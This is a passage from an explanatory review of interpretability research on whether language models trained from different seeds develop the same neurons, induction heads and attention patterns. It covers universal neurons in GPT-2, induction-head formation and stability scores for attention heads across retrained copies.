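Single-token neurons were the most common type. They are a little odd, because the model already has a separate starting vector for every token. One reason may be that GPT-2's tokenizer can give the same word several tokens. "On" has four, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it. Some of the neurons distinguish between "on" as a whole word, at the start of a longer word and in the middle of one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses such neurons to add information that doesn't fit in the starting vectors.

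For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one letter neuron had an excess correlation above 0.5. The relative sizes of the families are less informative, because the tests probably missed many context neurons. A program can easily check whether a token begins with "b", but it's much harder to check whether a passage concerns a particular topic.

The universal neurons also detect fewer different features than their number suggests, because many of them seem to detect the same one. For example, the team found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a sequence. But very few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights. They may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, or they may detect the same feature with partly independent errors, which would make them more accurate together than any one alone.

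### Neurons identified by their effects

In the later layers, what a neuron does is often easier to describe than what activates it. The last matrix in the model, the *unembedding*, turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this matrix by a neuron's output weights shows which scores the neuron raises or lowers, excluding its effects through later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all the universal neurons in the later layers belonged to one of three types. *Prediction neurons* raise the scores of a group of related tokens and leave most others unchanged. One raises the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. *Suppression neurons* lower the scores of a group of related tokens, such as those that contain an opening parenthesis. *Partition neurons* divide the whole vocabulary in two, for example by raising the scores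 of all tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. This shows that the models have the same types of neurons at similar depths, which is weaker agreement than a match between individual neurons, because two models could have equally many suppression neurons that suppress different tokens.

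Suppression neurons activate more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of year tokens activates more often just before a year. This makes sense if the neuron responds when a year is plausible but not certain, and reduces a score that earlier neurons set too high.

*Entropy neurons* change how confident the model is rather than which token it favours. The first example was neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its output weights are the 15th largest in the model, but they point in a direction that has almost no effect through the unembedding, so the neuron barely changes the token scores directly. It acts through the final LayerNorm, which divides the final vector by its size. When the neuron adds a long vector in that direction, the size grows, and the division shrinks the rest of the vector, including the parts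 that determine the scores.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the neuron halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model is less certain but ranks the tokens in the same order.

The team tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at different values and comparing the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values increased the size of the final vector and spread the probabilities more evenly, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. Neuron 2882 in the previous layer has output weights that point in almost the opposite direction, and it makes the model more confident. The experiment does not show that the model normally uses the pair to express uncertainty, and raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes made the model more certain.

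GPT-2 small has a similar pair. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports neurons that work the same way in LLaMA2 7B, a much larger model from a different family, so the mechanism does not seem specific to GPT-2.

*Attention-deactivating neurons* affect the attention heads in later layers. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. Instead, heads often put nearly all their attention on the marker at the start of the sequence. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the vector that the head would copy from this marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending to the marker effectively switches the head off.

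Some neurons write in a direction that makes a particular head attend to the marker. For instance, when the team removed the contribution of neuron 3594 in layer 4 from the input to the first head in layer 5, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. Other neurons reduce a head's attention to the marker and increase the head's output.

The evidence that these last two families recur across seeds is weaker than for the families defined by activation. The detailed experiments on entropy neurons used one seed of each GPT-2 size, and those on attention used one seed of GPT-2 medium. These experiments show how the mechanisms work, but not how many seeds have a neuron with each function.

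### When they appear and what happens without them

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared the neurons of five GPT-2 small seeds after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the full run). They used 5 million tokens and the same measure, except that they compared model a with each of the other four models separately and then averaged the four shares, instead of averaging over the other models first.

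| Training steps | Share above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At every threshold, most of the increase came before 200,000 steps. At 100,000 steps, the share above 0.5 was already 83% of its value at 300,000, so the results do not show when the neurons first appear. Earlier checkpoints, which the public GPT-2 runs include, could show whether the neurons form while predictions from different seeds are moving apart or only after those predictions begin to converge again.

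More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, compared with about 6% if the universal neurons were chosen at random each time. The share was over 90% in the last two layers and lower in the layers just before the middle of the network. Some of the losses may be trivial, since a neuron whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 no longer counts as universal even though it has hardly changed.

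To test whether the universal neurons matter, Nandan and colleagues *ablated* them, which here means setting their outputs to zero. They measured the rise in loss and the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Ablating them raised the loss and changed the predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer, while ablating other neurons had little effect.

The comparison does not control for weight norm or firing rate, although universal neurons differ from the rest in both. A neuron with large weights adds more to the residual stream when it is active, so removing it should do more damage whether or not it has a counterpart in another seed. Removing a neuron that rarely fires should do less damage, because setting it to zero changes little on tokens where its output is already near zero. Nandan and colleagues compared the two groups within each layer, so depth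 alone does not explain the result. A fair test would still pair each universal neuron with a non-universal one of similar weight norm and firing rate.

Neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence marker may also make the effect of ablation harder to interpret. Most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium are of this kind. If the same is true of GPT-2 small, ablating them could disrupt the marker's vector and, with it, the mechanism that switches attention heads off. The loss would then rise sharply because of damage at one position, even if the other universal neurons were no more important than average.

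The result for the comparison group is also surprising because, according to the paper, that group included all the neurons that were not universal, about 94% of the total. If GPT-2 small really works almost as well with that many MLP neurons set to zero, that would be a much more remarkable finding than the importance of the universal ones. It needs replication before anyone relies on the contrast between the groups.

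Zero may also be an unnatural value for some neurons, in which case setting them to zero puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. Pochinkov (2024) proposes setting each neuron to its most common activation instead. The two methods should give similar results for neurons that are usually inactive, but can differ for neurons active on most tokens.

### Why few matching neurons need not mean few shared features

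The rate of 1% to 5% depends heavily on the threshold, which is one reason not to read it as the share of features that two models have in common. Gurnee and colleagues say that no principle determines where to set the threshold. In Nandan and colleagues' results at 300,000 steps, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share of universal neurons to 11.33%, and raising it to 0.6 reduces the share to 2.41%. In GPT-2 small, these shares correspond to about 4,200 and 900 neurons. The distribution has no gap that separates neurons with a counterpart from neurons without one.

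A more serious problem is that two models can have exactly the same features and no universal neurons. Suppose that four features, F, G, H and K, vary independently and by the same amount. Model A has one neuron for each. Model B also has four neurons, but each one combines all four features:

- Neuron 1: F + G + H + K
- Neuron 2: F + G − H − K
- Neuron 3: F − G + H − K
- Neuron 4: F − G − H + K

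The correlation between model A's neuron for F and any neuron in model B is 0.5, because F accounts for a quarter of the variance of each, and the correlation is the square root of that share. The same is true of the best matches for G, H and K. After we subtract any positive baseline, every neuron in model A falls below the threshold. But the average of model B's four neurons is exactly F, and similar sums recover the other three features. Nothing is missing from model B. (The example leaves out σ, which would complicate the sums.)

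Real networks also seem to represent at least some features with combinations of neurons, as we would expect from superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found many such features in early layers. In those layers, a search for single matching neurons will miss features that both models have. Because the search doesn't show how many it misses, the low match rate doesn't establish whether most features are shared. Superposition also affects similarity scores for whole layers.

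Correlation can also wrongly match neurons that detect different things, such as fur and dog bodies, because their activations would often rise together. A correlation of 0.8 between two neurons means that a linear relation accounts for 64% of the variance of each. The remaining 36% may come partly from rare features that only one of them detects.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the low rate that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does, not that the networks have little in common. They suggest repeating the comparison with a large learned dictionary of directions, which is more likely to contain the models' actual features.

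## Induction heads and previous-token heads

Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying from its earlier occurrence, are the best-known components that recur from model to model. An induction head usually relies on a simpler head in an earlier layer, called a *previous-token head*, and the two form the *induction circuit*. Researchers have reported induction heads in models of many sizes and designs, but they have not all defined the term the same way, and most studied only one seed of each model.

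### How the circuit works

Suppose a model reads "Ada Lovelace wrote because Ada" and treats each word as one token. "Lovelace" is now a good guess for the next token, even if the name never appeared in the training data. The circuit produces this guess in two steps. First, the previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. Then the induction head, working at the second "Ada", compares the current token with what the previous-token head added at each position:

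| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Matches the current token, "Ada"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | nothing | no |
| 2 | Lovelace | "comes after Ada" | yes |
| 3 | wrote | "comes after Lovelace" | no |
| 4 | because | "comes after wrote" | no |
| 5 | Ada | "comes after because" | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2, copies the token it finds there and raises the score of "Lovelace".

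Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain why a single head cannot do this. A head decides how much to attend from position i to position j by comparing a *query*, W_Q xᵢ, with a *key*, W_K xⱼ. In a one-layer model, xⱼ contains the token at position j but nothing about the token before it. After a previous-token head has acted, the vector is roughly

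xⱼ = e(tⱼ) + P e(tⱼ₋₁)

where e(t) is the starting vector of token t, and the matrix P describes how the previous-token head copies. If the key depends mainly on the second term, the attention score becomes

score(i, j) ≈ e(tᵢ)ᵀ M e(tⱼ₋₁), with M = W_QᵀW_K P

The head works as an induction head if M makes this score large whenever tᵢ and tⱼ₋₁ are the same token. (The formulas leave out normalisation and information about position.)

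Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning with an architecture that mixes each key with the key of the preceding position. This gives a head information about the preceding token without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models normally make little use of distant context, but with this change they learned to use it, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training.

Two models can have induction heads that behave alike but work differently, because the two-step circuit is not the only way to produce the behaviour. Olsson's team saw signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, which adds a position vector to every token. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

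### Two definitions of an induction head

The mechanistic definition refers to the two-step circuit, which Anthropic researchers worked out from the weights of two-layer transformers without MLP blocks. They could not do the same for large models with MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues adopted a behavioural definition, based on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice in a row. The tokens follow no pattern except the repetition, so a model can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first.

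A head must pass two tests on this sequence. It must attend to the right place, and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to. The *prefix-matching score* measures the attention. For a random sequence of n tokens, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ α(i, i − n + 1)

where i runs over the second copy and α(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. With n = 50, the score is the average attention to the token 49 places back, which is the one that followed the current token in the first copy.

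Passing these tests is weak evidence of how a head works. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that many readers wrongly think researchers have established the mechanism in large models. It adds that heads that do something complicated on ordinary text may fall back on induction when the text is random. For example, two kinds of head in GPT-2 small score highly on both tests, but in one known circuit the heads of one kind indirectly use information from the heads of the other. A head in Olsson's largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, had a prefix-matching score of 0.85. When the same text appeared in English, French and German, that head also attended to the word that should come next in translation.

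### Recurrence across sizes and designs

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and the full-scale ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure how much a model gains from context, they subtracted its loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, heads that passed the prefix-matching test appeared and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

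The evidence that induction heads caused the gain is strongest in small models without MLP blocks, where removing the heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context. In small models with MLP blocks, removing them showed that they contribute, but only suggested that they account for most of the gain. The team did not remove heads from the full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly that the heads form at the same time as the gain appears, measured at only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model.

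The team trained each model only once, so the result doesn't show how much two runs of the same model with different seeds would differ. All models trained on the same dataset also saw the same examples in the same order. But models of different sizes cannot have the same starting weights, so the result does suggest that induction heads don't need unusually favorable starting weights to form.

Later surveys have the same limitation. *Induction Mosaic* maps the heads of about 40 open models by their average attention to the token after the previous copy, which covers the attention part of the behavioural definition but not the copying. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, looked for induction in the residual stream instead of in single heads. He slightly shrank one token's vector at the start of the model and measured which later positions changed. The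 input was a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by its repeat. The strongest response should come 64 places later if the model merely recognises repeated tokens, but 63 places later if it uses the first copy to predict the second, because the next token there is the repeat of the shrunken one.

In GPT-2-XL, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the peak shifted from 64 to 63 as the signal passed through the layers. In Gemma the shift happened mostly between layers 15 and 20 of 26, and in GPT-2-XL it was smooth and spread over about 15 of the 48 layers. In Llama the peak moved back and forth several times before settling. The three models share the behaviour but appear to build it up differently, which could be due to their designs and training data as well as their seeds.

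### When the heads appear in different seeds

Trott compared seeds directly, but studied previous-token heads rather than induction heads. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and gave every model ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. At each of 16 checkpoints, he computed each head's average share of attention from a token to the one before it, and recorded the highest value in each model.

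The resulting curves were very similar. Their average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In nearly all the models, attention to the previous token rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. This rise comes shortly before predictions from different seeds start to converge again.

Some of this correlation comes from the shape of the curves, which all start low, rise once and level off. If two models each jumped from zero to their final level, one at the 11th of the 16 checkpoints and the other at the 12th, their curves would still correlate at 0.87. The average of 0.99 is higher, so the timing seems to agree to within about one checkpoint. But the checkpoints in this part of training are about a factor of two apart, so smaller differences could easily go unnoticed.

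Larger models formed previous-token heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their best heads gave a larger share of attention to the previous token. The location of these heads was less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their location varied more between model sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his results don't show what the models use them for.

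Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, timed the induction heads themselves, using the prefix-matching score. They fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of training updates before the score starts to rise, B is the number of sequences in each update, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, while the average over three seeds was about 3,200.

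The seed made little difference to the timing. Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds with each of six combinations of B and C. Between combinations, the average onset ranged from about 800 to 20,000 updates, while the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2% to 16%. (These figures treat the reported values as base-10 logarithms, which fits the formula.)

Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads appeared, although Trott found that previous-token heads appear earlier in larger models. The two studies measured different heads and defined onset differently, so they do not necessarily conflict. For the sequence length and update size that Olsson and colleagues used, the formula predicts an onset at about 0.4 billion tokens, but they observed it at 2.5 billion. One possible reason is learning-rate warm-up, which lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens in their small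 models.

### The circuit in four seeds of one model

The most direct comparison of the whole circuit is in *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed four copies of a transformer, each trained from a different seed. The transformer has 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks. The study measured *susceptibilities*, which describe how a head's weights affect different predictions, rather than searching for heads that attend to particular tokens.

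To compute one, they randomly shift the weights of a single head by small amounts and record how the loss changes. The susceptibility of head C for a particular next token is

χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L)

where ΔL is the change in average loss caused by shifting the head's weights, ℓ is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss. If the shifts that damage the model overall tend to damage this prediction even more, χ is negative, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

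The team collected these values in a table with a row for each of about 260,000 tokens and a column for each head. They then ran principal component analysis on each layer separately to find the main patterns of variation. The first component was nearly uniform across heads and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second component separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. It also separated repeated pairs of tokens from word endings, as one would expect if the circuit supports repetition and the other heads oppose it.

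This held in all four seeds, although different heads made up the circuit each time. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, list the heads that earlier work had identified in each seed. The number before the colon is the layer and the number after it is the head, both counted from 0:

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
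| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The current-token head attends to the token at the current position, and Baker and colleagues count it as part of the circuit. The head numbers differ between seeds because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The number of heads in each role also differs, which relabeling the heads cannot explain. Seeds 1 and 4 use two heads for each of the two roles, while seeds 2 and 3 use one.

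The agreement is more convincing because the susceptibilities reproduced a grouping researchers had already found with other methods. However, the second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so it describes a small part of how the heads respond. The model also has only two layers, so the previous-token head has to be in the first and the induction head in the second. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the heads would form in the same places each time a deeper model was trained.

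Wang and colleagues also found that one group of tokens developed differently across seeds. When they plotted tokens by their susceptibilities, the tokens that follow a run of spaces formed a distinct group in every seed by the end of training. In seeds 1 and 2 this group first separated from the other tokens and later rejoined them, but in seeds 3 and 4 it never separated.

### In what sense the heads are the same

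Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models can correspond. Applied to the heads in this circuit, they give different answers:

| Axis | What the two models share | Evidence from different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The heads do the same job | Good for the four seeds of the 3-million-parameter model; in Pythia, only the attention to the previous token |
| Developmental | The heads appear at the same point in training | Strong for both kinds of head |
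| Positional | The heads are in the same place | Weak: in Pythia the layer varies |
| Relational | The heads interact with other components in the same way | Present in the four seeds, but two layers allow no other order |
| Configurational | The heads occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space | Not tested in these experiments |

According to Trott, only functional correspondence is strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same, while the other four axes add detail and confidence. Functional correspondence does not require a shared mechanism, so a GPT-2 model that shifts positions and one that uses a previous-token head would both meet the behavioural definition. Because the public GPT-2 replications can all use either mechanism, they could show whether models of one architecture ever learn different mechanisms from different seeds.

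### Why this circuit recurs

Induction greatly reduces the loss, and a model can learn it early. Text constantly repeats names, technical terms and fixed phrases, and the same simple rule works for all of them. Trott adds that the rule depends on the tokens themselves, which the model is trained to predict, rather than on a human concept that the model might represent differently.

Aoyama and colleagues tested how much the circuit depends on repetition. Induction heads never formed when they trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, more than 95% of which contained no repeated pair. They also generated artificial text, controlling how often a token A that was earlier followed by B appears again and how often B follows it the second time. When 10% of tokens were repeats of this kind, induction heads formed if B followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time.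 Even with repetition, no head reached a high prefix-matching score if the next token did not depend on the current one in the text's underlying statistics.

These results explain why models trained from different seeds develop the same kinds of heads. The models all train on text with the same repetitions, and a transformer has few simple ways to exploit those repetitions. A network trained on addition modulo 113, by contrast, can use many equally good frequencies.

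For the same reason, induction heads are a poor basis for a general claim about universality. Their formation coincides with a visible bump in the loss curve, whereas many other abilities, such as arithmetic, would affect the loss too little to show there. A feature that helps with one rare topic reduces the average loss only slightly, and several arrangements of heads and neurons might serve equally well. Induction heads support the narrower claim that training tends to reproduce a component that brings a large, early gain and has few alternatives. To find out how typical they are, researchers have to compare all the heads in a model, as Bali and colleagues did.

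### How much in-context learning depends on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning* in large models. Much of the disagreement over this proposal depends on how researchers define in-context learning. Olsson's team meant the fall in loss as the context gets longer. Others mean *few-shot learning*, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task, such as words with their opposites, and the model must solve another.

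Evidence now favours *function vector heads* over induction heads as the drivers of few-shot learning. The outputs of function vector heads carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from each group and found that the function vector heads drive few-shot learning. The top 2% of heads by each score overlapped little, and the function vector heads were slightly deeper in the network.

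Function vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores, and induction heads tend to have fairly high function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept any head in the top 2% for induction when they removed function vector heads, and kept any head in the top 2% for function vector score when they removed induction heads. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out the heads that score highly on both measures, which may be among the most important.

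*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested both meanings of in-context learning in three models with 3 billion parameters: an ordinary model, a grown model that gained layers during training, and a looped model that uses some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function vector heads damaged few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function vector heads also raised loss more at first, but that increase then largely levelled off. The increase from removing induction heads kept growing, and late in the 4,096-token context it became the larger of the two in the grown and looped models.

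Induction heads may also depend on more than a previous-token head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a model on sequences in which the correct next token depends on a wider context. Removing a set of "context matching" heads made the induction heads worse at learning where to attend and reduced the model's accuracy much more than removing the same number of random heads.

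This dispute matters for comparisons between seeds because an attention score shows that a head is present, but not how much the model relies on it. In the 2026 experiments, the grown and looped models relied more on their induction heads than the ordinary model did. Two seeds of the same model could also differ in how much they rely on these heads, even if the heads had identical prefix-matching scores and appeared at the same training step. To test this, researchers would have to remove the induction heads from several seeds and compare how much performance drops.

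## Stability of attention heads layer by layer

Bali and colleagues compared every head in every layer across retrained copies of the same model, rather than looking for one kind of head.

Their models are small GPT-style transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks. The team trained each design with both Adam and AdamW, which gives 24 configurations, and used 50 seeds for each, trained on 2 billion tokens. They also trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, in two more configurations with five seeds each, on 9 billion tokens. This gives 1,210 models in total. The paper counts all 26 configurations as separate architectures, although half of them differ from the other half mainly in the training algorithm.

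### How the score works

An attention pattern forms a table with one row per token. To compare two heads on a prompt, the team writes each table out as one long vector and computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they have no non-zero entries in common. It then averages over 100 prompts. For head h in one model, the *anchor*, the stability score is

S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ maxₖ s(h, k)

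where s(h, k) is the average similarity between h and head k, the maximum covers all heads in the same layer of retrained copy n, and the sum covers the N − 1 copies other than the anchor.

In an invented example with a three-token prompt, the anchor head attends to the previous token. The same layer of the retrained copy has two heads, X and Y.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Similarity to anchor head |
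|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor head | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | |
| Head X | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| Head Y | 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.97 |

For head X, the products of matching entries add up to 2 and each vector has length √3, so the similarity is 2/3. Head Y is the best match, so the anchor head's score against this copy is 0.97. If the anchor head's best match in a second copy scored 0.89, its stability over the two copies would be 0.93.

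Because the search covers the whole layer, the order of the heads doesn't matter. Several anchor heads can share the same best match. A layer's stability is the average over its heads.

### The dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, trained with Adam, Bali and colleagues found that stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 and rose again towards the end. Their other deep models had the same dip. In those with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

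The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. The models with 2 to 8 layers share their training data and most settings, so they allow a fairly clean comparison of depth. GPT-2 small also differs from them in data, width and number of seeds, so it is weaker evidence that depth is the cause.

Some middle-layer heads might score low because their closest match is in a different layer of the other model. To check, the team repeated the search over all of that model's layers. Scores rose only slightly, as expected with more candidates, and the overall trend was similar. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, although matches for middle-layer heads were spread more widely over neighbouring layers. Matches in other layers therefore explain little of the dip in scores.

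Stability also fell sharply as prompts got longer. The team cut each of 20 texts to 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 words, so that only the length changed. They attribute the drop to longer prompts leaving more room for interactions between tokens to vary. The way the score is calculated probably contributes too. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is identical for every head. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token also agree on the second row, but on no later row. Their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is therefore 2/n, which is 0.40 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50, so very short prompts make unrelated heads look alike. Even the longest prompts tested are short compared with the 1,024 tokens these models can read.

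### What score unrelated heads would get

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing how well unrelated heads would match, and the paper reports no baseline from chance matches or untrained models. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this problem in their neuron comparison by subtracting the best match in a randomly rotated basis. The stability score also depends partly on the number of candidates, since the best of 16 matches tends to be closer than the best of 8. That may be why the gap between layers was slightly smaller in models with 16 heads per layer.

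Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the others in its layer, which comes close to a baseline for the stability score. Heads in the middle layers were the most distinct, while those in early and late layers resembled one another. When the heads in a layer are nearly identical, each will have a close match in any retrained copy, so redundancy could account for some of the high stability in early and late layers. Subtracting the within-layer similarity from the stability score would show how much of the middle-layer dip remains, but the paper doesn't do this.

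Attention to the first token probably makes some heads with different functions look alike. This pattern, called an *attention sink*, effectively switches heads off in GPT-2 medium. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends strongly to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. A head with a different trigger would have the same attention pattern on any prompt that triggered neither head.

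Even active heads can score highly for this reason. Suppose two heads both give 80% of their attention to the first token, and each gives the remaining 20% to a token that receives none from the other head. In each row where this happens, the similarity is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, although the first token is the only one both heads attend to. If each head gives only 50% to the first token, the similarity falls to 0.50.

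Sinks could also produce the shape of the curve. Barbero and colleagues found fewer sinks in the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models than elsewhere. A score inflated by sinks would dip there even if heads at every depth varied equally between seeds. However, sinks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two heads with strong sinks would still look alike on long prompts, so the sharp fall in the score as prompts get longer suggests that many heads do differ.

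The prevalence of attention sinks in these particular models is unknown. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports them even in Pythia-14M. In the team's own model, which had about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, 18% of heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. Recomputing the stability score without the first token would show how much sinks affect it.

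### Attention patterns and what heads do

The stability score measures where a head attends, but not what it copies from there. Two heads that both attend to the previous token would score 1.0 even if one copied the token's spelling and the other its part of speech.

The opposite error is also possible and may be more common in the middle layers. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic examined individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found that attention patterns are typically harder to read in middle layers than in early ones. One middle-layer head tends to attend between a place and something that does not belong with it. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in the same country, it attended more to the one foreign city than to any of the others.

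In an ordinary passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", for no apparent reason. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, and the later head responded to it. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

If the earlier head in a model trained from another seed stored the same information on a neighbouring word, the later head would attend to that word instead. The two models would perform the same computation in the same order, but their later heads would count as different under the stability score. There is less room for this in early layers, because fewer heads have already moved information between words. Some of the middle-layer dip could therefore reflect different storage positions rather than different functions, though nobody has yet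 measured how much.

### The effect of weight decay

Bali and colleagues found that less stable layers tend to have larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends. The correlation between stability and query weight size was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations. Eight of the 26 have only two layers, so their correlation can only be 1 or −1. In the other 18, it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

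If growing weights cause instability, limiting their growth should help. AdamW does this through weight decay, which the team set to 0.1, while the Adam runs used none. With AdamW, stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them, but only a little in the shallower models with MLP blocks. Validation perplexity stayed nearly the same. AdamW also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers, but it did not change which layers those were.

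The 8-layer result is the more trustworthy of the two highlighted comparisons because those runs used a learning rate of 0.0001 with both Adam and AdamW. GPT-2 small used 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, so its improvement could come from weight decay, the learning rate or both.

Weight decay may also raise the score by creating more sinks. Gu and colleagues varied it in otherwise identical models and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention:

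| Weight decay | Share of heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |

At the value Bali's team used, the increase is only three percentage points, probably too little to explain a clear gain in stability. But Gu and colleagues also found weaker sinks at lower learning rates, so both differences between the GPT-2 small runs have effects in the same direction. There is reasonably good evidence that a routine training choice changes how similar attention patterns are across seeds while barely affecting performance. Whether it also makes the heads' functions more similar is untested.

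### The residual stream

Models whose heads differ still make similar predictions, so Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream, taking its activations just after each layer's attention heads have added their output. They used CKA, which ignores rotations. For each model, one first builds a table K of similarities between every pair of activations, here with a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. After centring the tables K and L of the two models, one computes

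CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the length of K written out as a vector. A high value means that inputs which are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

The residual stream scored higher on stability than the attention heads in every configuration shown, with both training algorithms. The paper concludes that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that feed into it.

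The two scores don't fully support that conclusion, because they are not on the same scale. Both are cosines, but a high head score requires a single component with a nearly identical pattern, while CKA compares the overall arrangement of a whole layer's activations and doesn't require any component to match. Their values for unrelated models also differ. Suppose that in each of two models, every activation has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.6 with every other. The two tables of similarities are then identical and CKA is 1, even if the models have nothing else in common. Real activations are not perfectly equidistant, but the closer they are to equidistant, the weaker a high CKA is as evidence that the models are similar.

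The two models also read the same text. Each token enters the residual stream as a vector that depends on which token it is, so two occurrences of "the" start out close together in any model, even an untrained one. Comparing two untrained models would show how much of the CKA score comes from this. Without that comparison, it is plausible that the residual stream is similar across seeds, but subtracting a head stability of 0.7 from a CKA of 0.9 does not show how much more stable the residual stream is than the heads.

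### Whether unstable heads matter more

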